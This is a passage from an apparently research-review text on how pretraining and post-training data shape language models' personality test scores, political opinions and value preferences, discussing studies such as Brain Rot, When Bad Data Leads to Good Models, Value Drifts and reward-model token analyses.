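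However, extraversion fell in all eleven versions, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps further training of any kind. A twelfth version trained on a general sample of web text would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

Comparing the versions with each other avoids this problem. If all eleven had the same true score on a trait, sampling noise alone would make the highest score exceed the lowest by about 0.29 points on average, and by more than 0.42 points only one time in twenty. The actual gaps are 0.25 for extraversion, 0.28 for agreeableness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.50 for openness and 0.53 for conscientiousness. The corpora probably produced different scores on openness and conscientiousness, but the differences on extraversion and agreeableness are no larger than chance would produce. Each corpus had only one training run, and repeating a run with the text in another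 order might also change the scores.

### Personality or a preferred answer

Even a real difference in scores may not reflect a difference in personality. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave the same 989 statements to five older base models in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* GPT-NeoX 20B chose "Very Accurate" 99 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the letters in front of the options, four of the five models chose "Very Accurate" for every statement. They also chose it when the statement was blank.

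A model that always answers "Very Accurate" scores 3.62 on neuroticism, and one that always answers "Very Inaccurate" scores 2.38, because agreement counts as neurotic on about two thirds of that trait's statements. A model's neuroticism score can therefore move anywhere between these values even if the statements have no effect on its answers.

In the same study, GPT-Neo 2.7B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" 79 percent of the time. It scored 2.75 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of 1.16, nearly the same as Llama 3 after training on Gutenberg (2.75 and 1.15).

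Song and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate what a change in preferred answers would do. If a model ignores the statements, its score on a trait is

3 + k · b,

where b is its average lean toward agreement, from −2 to 2, and k depends on how many of the trait's statements count in each direction. The value of k is 0.31 for neuroticism, 0.19 for openness, 0.14 for extraversion, 0.05 for conscientiousness and −0.04 for agreeableness. A shift of 1.25 points toward disagreement would lower neuroticism by 0.39, as Gutenberg did. It would also match the changes in extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness to within a tenth of a point. The one mismatch is openness, which should have fallen by 0.24 and fell by 0.01. With a standard error of 0.13, that mismatch is not large enough to rule the explanation out.

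So the old books may have made the model calmer, or just more inclined to choose "inaccurate". Repeating the test with the options reversed would help tell these apart, but *Experiences Build Characters* reports no such test.

### Do commands, pronouns and sentence length explain the scores?

The paper describes the link between linguistic features and traits as causal, and its published figures allow a simple check of that claim. Each feature came with a prediction about one trait, and the table gives the correlation between that feature and trait across the eleven versions.

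| Feature of the text | Predicted effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More commands | more extraversion | −0.32 |
| More varied vocabulary | more openness | −0.13 |
| Longer sentences | more conscientiousness | 0.34 |
| More variation in sentiment | more neuroticism | −0.32 |
| More detachment | less agreeableness | −0.09 |

With eleven data points, a correlation has to be above about 0.60 or below about -0.60 to be statistically significant. None of these comes close, and three have the wrong sign. The Gutenberg text, for example, has the greatest variation in sentiment but produced the lowest neuroticism.

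Combining features does not explain the scores either. One possible rule is that long sentences raise conscientiousness only when the vocabulary is repetitive, but PubMed Central with Wikipedia has the second most varied vocabulary of the eleven corpora and the highest conscientiousness score. Five features also form ten pairs, so with only eleven corpora, some pair will fit almost any pattern of scores. A proper test would change one feature at a time, for instance by rewriting the same documents without commands and training on both versions.

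The paper also relates the scores to exam results and concludes that models do best with either very expressive or very muted personalities. The scores are noisy, which makes this conclusion less reliable. The added training usually lowered exam accuracy somewhat, even in the subject of the training text. After training on court opinions, accuracy on the law questions in MMLU fell from 73.9 to 70.2 percent.

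### Popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four post-trained models on either junk tweets or control tweets. The junk tweets were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while the control tweets were over 100 tokens long and had none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets by quality instead. All the models then went through another short round of instruction tuning.

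The researchers gave the models TRAIT, the test built from everyday situations. The table shows the psychopathy scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on different mixtures. Before this training, the model scored 2.2.

| Definition of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Low quality | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 46.1 |

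The change from 39.7 to 75.7 is causal evidence that the choice of tweets affected the score. But long, unpopular tweets also raised it from 2.2 to 39.7, so about half of the total increase came from something the two conditions shared, such as training on any tweets or the repeated instruction tuning. The score also didn't rise consistently with the proportion of junk, since under the quality definition a mixture with 80 percent junk gave a much lower score than one with none.

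It is also unclear whether character changed. With step-by-step reasoning, the model trained on popular tweets answered 57.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 72.1 percent for its control. Weaker reasoning could explain part of the rise, as it might for OLMo 7B's high psychopathy score. The experiment also started from chat models, so it shows how further training can disturb a finished assistant. The same text may have a different effect during pretraining.

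### Toxic text from the start

Older work on toxic text mostly studied how to remove its effects. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining meant to reduce toxicity made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but a suitable prompt could still bring it out. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) varied the age, filtering and sources of the pretraining corpus, and found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of these choices without eliminating them. Toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it.

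In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at what this trade-off means for post-training. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus, and the team trained two models for each share. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a shortage of it cannot explain the results.

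They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity tests, and an automatic tool scored the output from 0 to 100. The table compares the models trained without 4chan text to those trained with 10 percent. Each cell gives the score on Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups and others, followed by the score on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
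|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |

The base models pretrained with 4chan text were clearly more toxic than the others, but they became the less toxic ones after every treatment, and the difference after DPO was large.

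This result seems to contradict the reweighting formula, which predicts that if both base models received the same rewards, the one that started out more toxic would stay more toxic. But in DPO each model learns directly from the same pairs of replies, and what it learns depends on how well it can tell toxic text from other text. Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point better, on average, from the internal states of a model whose training data included 4chan text. They argue that a concept a network rarely sees gets tangled up with unrelated ones, which makes it hard to suppress without side effects.

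The benefit has a limit. With 20 percent 4chan text, the scores after DPO rose again, to 29.3 and 16.0. The models were very small by current standards, and the experiment measured only toxicity. It doesn't show whether 4chan text made the models less agreeable or honest in ordinary conversations, or whether a milder forum would have the same effect.

Minder and colleagues tested a broader range of values on a larger model. Alongside the models with a planted persona, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model without training it to predict the harmful documents in its corpus, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. After the same post-training, they inferred its priorities among 16 values from its choices in moral dilemmas. It ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the model with no filtering, whereas the models trained from the start on moral reflections ranked truthfulness and justice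 highest. At least on this test, filtering out bad text changed the model's priorities much less than adding a consistent good example. However, the harmful documents stayed in the training data as context, so this was a weaker intervention than deleting them.

Post-training can also hide differences that the corpus caused. Tice and colleagues varied text about AI and found that post-training removed most of the effect on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the gap in misaligned choices remained.

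### Textbooks and old books

Some developers have replaced most of the corpus, most famously Microsoft, whose early Phi models learned largely from synthetic textbooks. Microsoft reported that Phi-1.5 was less likely to produce toxic continuations than larger models trained on web text. This fits the idea that textbooks bring out a milder character, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of textbook style, because Phi-1.5's corpus also differed in size and subject from those of the larger models, and another language model had written much of it. Niklaus and colleagues compared tutorials with web text in a more controlled way, but they measured only benchmark scores.

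Some experiments exclude web text completely by training models on historical text. GPT-1914 is a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that it reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern model did, though less coherently than GPT-4o. Given a passage about photography, GPT-1914 continued with advice on gelatine plates and exposure times.

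Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built a larger model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Its corpus has 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and 97.7 percent of it comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and scientific papers.

One test of TypewriterLM shows how much the style of a corpus matters. Claude rewrote questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. With the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Training on old books had clearly changed which way of writing was easiest for the model to predict. In terms of the mixture formula, a prompt in period prose better fits the writers in TypewriterLM's corpus.

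Luo and colleagues took unusual care to preserve this style during post-training. Replies written by a modern chat model would have taught TypewriterLM a modern assistant's manner, so the team took the replies from the historical documents and allowed only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Developers of other historical models have used modern language models in post-training. If one of these historical models sounds polite and balanced, this could come from its books or from the modern model used in its post-training.

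Luo and colleagues tested the model's knowledge, its language understanding and whether information from after 1913 had leaked in, but they did not measure its character. They warn that the model may produce text that people today find offensive, and that modern social values might have leaked in without their tests detecting them. Even if someone gave it a personality test, a difference from a web-trained model could come from the century in which the training text was written rather than its genre. Separating the two would take a third model, trained on the same amount of text from modern books.

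### Measuring the effect of a genre

No published experiment seems to have trained models from scratch on different shares of forum text, code or books and then compared their characters after identical post-training. In May 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* still listed as future work the question of which aspects of pretraining data shape personas.

*Social Priors* (2026) shows what such an experiment could look like, though it studied a different kind of text. It varied how much of a fixed training budget went to documents that portray the users of AI systems as antisocial. These documents replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 percent of the ordinary web text, with three training runs for each share. Models trained with 1 percent endorsed this view of people 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for models trained on web text alone.

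The effect on behavior, measured by how much money the models sent to another party, was less uniform. With 1 percent antisocial documents, the models sent an average of $4.38 for one set of documents and $5.41 for another, although both sets had changed the models' stated beliefs by the same amount. At 100 percent, the averages were $3.51 and $4.88. A test of genre would therefore need to measure what models do as well as what they say about themselves, and to use more than one collection of forum posts or novels.

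## Political opinions in the corpus, the base model and the chat model

Political opinions are easier to trace through training than temperament, because researchers can count the documents that support a policy and then ask the model about the same policy. Recent studies of this kind find a left-of-center lean in the training text and a weaker one in most base models. It is less clear how much pretraining contributes to a chat model's political opinions, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change a model's stated opinions within the first tenth of the SFT run.

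### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their corpora barely overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out the collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced political writing and nonpolitical text.

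| Training text | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4 percent of the documents in the base-training datasets take a political side, compared with 2.5 percent in the post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but by less than two to one in OLMo 3's base-training data and by more than six to one in its SFT data, which also contains less political text.

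The percentages are rough. On US news articles that people had rated, the labeling models correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the true skew may be larger. They also labeled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left or right. Half that error rate on ordinary web pages would produce the whole 5.4 percent, though mistakes should be rarer there because most neutral documents are about topics like arithmetic, cancer research and sports.

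Ceron and colleagues also looked at which news sites the documents came from, a check that relies less on the labels. Between 80 and 86 percent of the documents from rated outlets came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, so the makeup of the list would account for much of that result.

Left- and right-leaning documents also cover different topics. In OLMo 3's pretraining sample, some common topics, such as gender equality and affordable housing, appear only among the left-leaning documents, while others, such as taxes, free markets and Christianity, appear only among the right-leaning ones. The mixture formula therefore weights writers differently for a question about housing than for one about faith, so a single left-to-right ratio can't predict a model's answer to both.

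### Comparing the text with the model's answers

To compare text and model more closely, Ceron and colleagues scored each dataset on eight policy issues. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the score is

(S − O)/(S + O),

which runs from −1 to 1. In Falcon 2's corpus, 839 sampled documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, giving a score of 0.59. On "law and order" the counts were 705 and 919, a score of −0.13.

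The models were scored on their responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each statement was presented in six wordings, including a negated one, and with twelve sets of instructions. Sampling 30 answers to each combination gave 2,160 answers per statement, enough to separate a stable opinion from a reaction to one phrasing.

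The models generally favored social welfare, environmental protection, civil rights and minority protections, and international cooperation. They opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on immigration, and had no strong view on law and order. The datasets leaned the same way on each issue. The base models' stances were weaker, but those of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 were statistically significant on six of the eight issues. Pythia's were significant on four, and that model slightly favored limits on immigration.

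The next table gives the correlation between each model's scores and its training text's scores. Each correlation is calculated across all eight issues, so individual issues such as immigration have no separate figure.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
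| OLMo 3 after DPO | preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The pattern already appears in two of the three base models, and post-training barely increases the correlation. Pythia's result is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

These correlations don't show that the text caused the opinions, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that the pretraining corpora are so alike. Their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of OLMo 3's and Falcon 2's corpora also correlate at 0.96. If OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, its correlation with Falcon 2's corpus must be at least 0.75, although it never trained on that corpus. A causal test needs corpora with different politics, because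 three models trained on text with nearly the same politics are close to a single observation.

The labels could also contribute. GPT-5.4 mini, itself a chat model, labeled which documents support a policy. If it tends to label ambiguous passages as agreeing with the opinions it expresses, the opinions in the corpora will look closer to a chat model's than they are.

### Training on partisan text

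An older experiment did use corpora with different political leanings. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), using six collections of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the same three from Reddit. They filtered out hateful posts so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing.

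The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). RoBERTa completed "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response, which another model classified.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on a 20-point scale, and the news collections changed it by 0.64. Its economic score changed by 0.90 and 0.61, respectively. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push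 the model to the extremes.

This is causal evidence that partisan text changes the opinions a base model expresses, at least on this test. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a modern model, where a small share of political documents is mixed into a far larger corpus. The models were also never trained as assistants.

Feng and colleagues also compared 14 existing models and found that BERT and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest that books, which made up much of the early models' training text, are more conservative than the modern web. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of models also differ in design and in how they answer the test, and some of the later GPT models had received preference training.

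### Which groups do models agree with?

The best-known comparison of base and chat models uses opinion polls. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans. They read the probability a model gave to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the group's actual answers. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the agreement score is

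1 − W/(N − 1),

where *W* is the average number of steps along the scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The table shows two base models from OpenAI, a later OpenAI model with post-training, and a post-trained model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande-v2-beta |
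|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.782 |

The base models agreed most with moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, whereas AI21's stayed much like a base model. All the models poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's shift fits the published demographics of the people who rated replies for an earlier model, few of whom were over 65. They could not check who rated replies for the models they tested.

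The gaps between groups are small and hard to interpret, because the score can penalize a model for being confident even when it picks a group's most popular answer. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.83, while one that puts all its probability on the most popular answer scores 0.67. The drop from about 0.8 to 0.7 after post-training may therefore reflect growing confidence more than a change of opinion. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent, a level not found in any large group of Americans.

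A similar doubt applies to the base models' match with moderates. Base models' survey answers can be close to uniform once researchers correct for the models' preference for certain answer letters, so the best-matching group may simply be the one whose members are most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the answers, but reordering doesn't remove this problem.

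The post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, but on religion they agreed more with conservatives. That could reflect the uneven spread of topics in political text, though nobody has tested this in these models, whose training data OpenAI never released.

### Are base models really centrist?

Rozado (2024) gave eleven political tests to 24 chat models and five base models for *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. Most tests placed the chat models left of center. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored near the center, almost exactly as random answers would have.

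The base models' scores near the center could mean that pretraining leaves a model neutral, or that the base models weren't giving meaningful answers. On average, 42 percent of their replies were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. The replies counted as valid were also doubtful. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the automatic reading of the base models' answers only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the chat models. He called the base-model result inconclusive and pointed out that a test-taker with strong but contradictory views also scores near the center.

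In the same paper, he fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of left-leaning or right-leaning text, and the resulting models moved clearly in the intended direction. Later training can therefore produce a political leaning with little data, but this doesn't show that it produced the leaning of the 24 chat models.

Since 2025, researchers have mostly stopped treating base models as neutral. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three measures that don't need a base model to pick an option. One compares the base model's vocabulary with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "southern border". Another uses a language model to judge the base model's policy proposals, and the third scores how warmly the base model writes about politicians and other public figures. All three put base models slightly left of center,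 while the standard tests still put them in the middle. Every base model leaned less than the least partisan chat model. Incoherent text might also explain that difference, since random answers pull any average toward zero. If half of a model's answers are random, a lean of 4 points is measured as 2.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on seven survey questions. The base models never answered "yes" or "no" when asked directly, but they did when the prompt included answers to other survey questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions but reversed the leaning on a few, including stay-at-home parenting for two sizes of Llama. By this measure, many of the leanings were there before post-training. However, the method measures a model's answers after it has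 read someone's survey answers, which chat users don't normally supply.

### Tracking opinions during post-training

The studies above compare finished models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead measured opinions repeatedly during post-training. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3.

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The researchers adapted the questions from PRISM, a dataset of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five replies to every question, with "Response:" added to the prompt for base models. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with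 92 percent of them.

Averaging these probabilities over all replies on topic *T* gives v(T, s), the model's rate of stance *s*. The first measure is the drift between two checkpoints,

M = v(T, s) after − v(T, s) before.

The second, drift time, is the fraction of the training run that passes before the rate comes close to its highest or lowest point.

Two popular SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, led models to express different political views, though neither is meant to teach any. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, while Alpaca contains simple tasks with answers written by an OpenAI model. After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was much more often neutral about immigration, with a drift of 0.38 and a drift time of only 0.09. After training on Alpaca, its neutrality hardly changed (0.01), and its support for immigration rose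 by 0.15.

The difference comes from the datasets. In WildChat, 72 percent of the conversations related to the test topics were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat replies and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. Much of the trained model's apparent moderation is therefore refusal to answer, a pattern copied from GPT-3.5.

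### When preference training changes opinions

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the same models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a separate reward model and penalizes drift from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and it stops widening the probability gap between the better and worse replies once the gap is large enough.

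They report minimal change. That describes abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 in the UltraFeedback results, but understates the change on climate action, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The general explanation still makes sense, since the better and worse replies in most pairs take nearly the same political position and differ in tone, length or style. Under the reweighting formula, a reward that doesn't depend on stance leaves the ratio of supportive to opposed replies unchanged from SFT.

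To test this, they built a dataset in which the replies do disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version, the supporting reply was always the preferred one, and in the other, the opposing reply was. The table shows how far the Llama model previously trained on WildChat moved toward the preferred stance.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
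|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO turned a model that was nearly always neutral on abortion into one that nearly always took the side marked as preferred in the training data. So preference training can override SFT when the preferred and rejected responses differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans toward and shifts it only partway toward others. The immigration results roughly fit this conclusion, but the abortion results don't, because opposition increased even more than support.

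They attribute the differences between the algorithms to the formulas each one optimizes. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate twenty times that of PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, so the higher rate may account for some of DPO's larger effect. PPO doesn't always keep drift small. In models first trained on Alpaca, using PPO to favor the opposing replies raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. (The paper prints identical drifts for its Llama and Qwen models here, so one set is probably a mistake.) Weakening PPO's penalty also allowed more drift, as the reweighting formula predicts.

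### Pretraining or SFT?

Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between data and opinions, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT is the main source of a model's values. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Ceron and colleagues use a correlation across issues, which doesn't depend on how strong the opinions are overall. If SFT halved a model's stance score on all eight issues, its correlation with the pretraining corpus would not change, but Bhatia and colleagues would record a large drift toward neutrality. Pretraining could supply the direction of a model's opinions while SFT determines how often the model expresses them.

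We can't tell from OLMo 3 whether pretraining or SFT matters more, because both sets of data lean left and a left-leaning answer from the chat model could come from either. *Value Drifts* separates the effects of two SFT datasets by training each base model on each one. But Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of the study, so they never varied the pretraining text. Their results show that SFT can change a model's opinions on topics the SFT examples cover, but not where its opinions on other topics come from.

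Answering that would require base models with opposite politics and identical SFT. The closest result here comes from Feng and colleagues, who fine-tuned their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same set of more than 75,000 labeled examples. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 90.0 on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The right-leaning version scored 88.4 and 86.9. Some effect of the partisan text seems to have survived fine-tuning, but the differences were under two points, and a hate-speech detector is very different from an assistant that talks about politics.

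## Value differences between model families that survive the same fine-tuning

Few research groups can afford to pretrain two base models with opposite traits and then give them identical post-training. A cheaper option is to give the same post-training to existing base models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Any difference that remains must come from the base models.

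Researchers have run versions of this test on one-word value judgments, reasoning errors, and the balance between honesty and kindness. Some difference between model families remained each time.

### Freedom and love

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten public reward models, which are language models retrained to score replies by human preferences. The researchers gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They used single tokens because there are too many possible longer answers to score. One developer had trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

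Christian and colleagues then tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used a dictionary from psychology that separates agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They asked 54 questions, made up of 27 ways to ask for the best thing and 27 ways to ask for the worst.

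When the question was about the best thing, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Familiarity with a word like "freedom" would not explain the reversal, because it would raise the word's rank as an answer to both questions.

Both families favored relationships, but Llama did so by a smaller margin. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

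A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the result for care clearly reversed. The Llama-based models favored authority words in answer to both questions, which looks more like a habit of word choice than a value.

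These reward models had all been through several rounds of training, so Christian and colleagues looked for the agency difference in the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by log probability, with rank 1 the most probable. Let g be the median rank of the communion nouns minus the median rank of the agency nouns, so that a higher g means a stronger lean toward agency. The test is whether

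[g(Llama) − g(Gemma)] for "best" − [g(Llama) − g(Gemma)] for "worst"

differs from zero. It does, with F(1,208) = 43.2. The F statistic compares an effect with the leftover variation in the data and is about 1 when there is no effect. For the instruction-tuned versions, F was 58.3.

The test has 208 degrees of freedom. Two models, two kinds of word and 54 wordings of two questions give 216 median ranks, and subtracting one for each of the eight group averages leaves 208. The result is therefore strong evidence that these two base models differ consistently across wordings of those two questions, but not that they would differ on other questions. The ranking also covers only the 82 nouns, which a base model may be unlikely to write at all.

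### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

The reweighting formula gives the trained model when the starting model and the reward are known. Christian and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x)/π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every reply to prompt *x*. This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, but the formula still describes how they differ, and the result is called an implicit reward.

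In practice, the largest log ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 percent of the time and Llama 50 percent. The log ratio is 1.6 and the score is 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of about 0.000000003. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and those words received the ten highest scores.

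They then compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score, so it was the most typical of Llama. The token most typical of Gemma reflected a formatting habit: it was the asterisks that begin bold text. "Love" had the second-lowest score.

The tokens near Llama's end of the list include "Friend" and several fragments, such as "Un", "Har" and "Lib", which could begin "Unity", "Harmony" and "Liberty". A one-token test records only the first piece of a word that the tokenizer splits, so it may miss some of Llama's communion answers.

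Repeating the comparison with seven Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models gave 21 pairs, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The results are not independent, because the pairs share the same ten models. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

Some of that growth may occur because larger Gemma models are more confident in their answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 against the smallest Gemma to 1.29 against the largest. Llama's probability is the same in both comparisons, so the change comes from Gemma. If Llama answers "Freedom" 25 percent of the time, a fall in Gemma's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 percent would produce almost exactly this rise, even though both Gemma models would almost never give that answer. The scores for "Love" are consistent with a large Gemma model answering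 "Love" nearly 100 percent of the time and Llama doing so about 40 percent of the time.

### Identical preference data

To control for differences in later training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same settings and the same pairs of better and worse replies. They took about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

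During the Skywork run, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Training moved each model toward the other. The Gemma version came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama version came to score "marriages" and "families" higher. The amount of data affected the final gap, but the choice of dataset made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between the two model families.

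The difference was more persistent for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close it.

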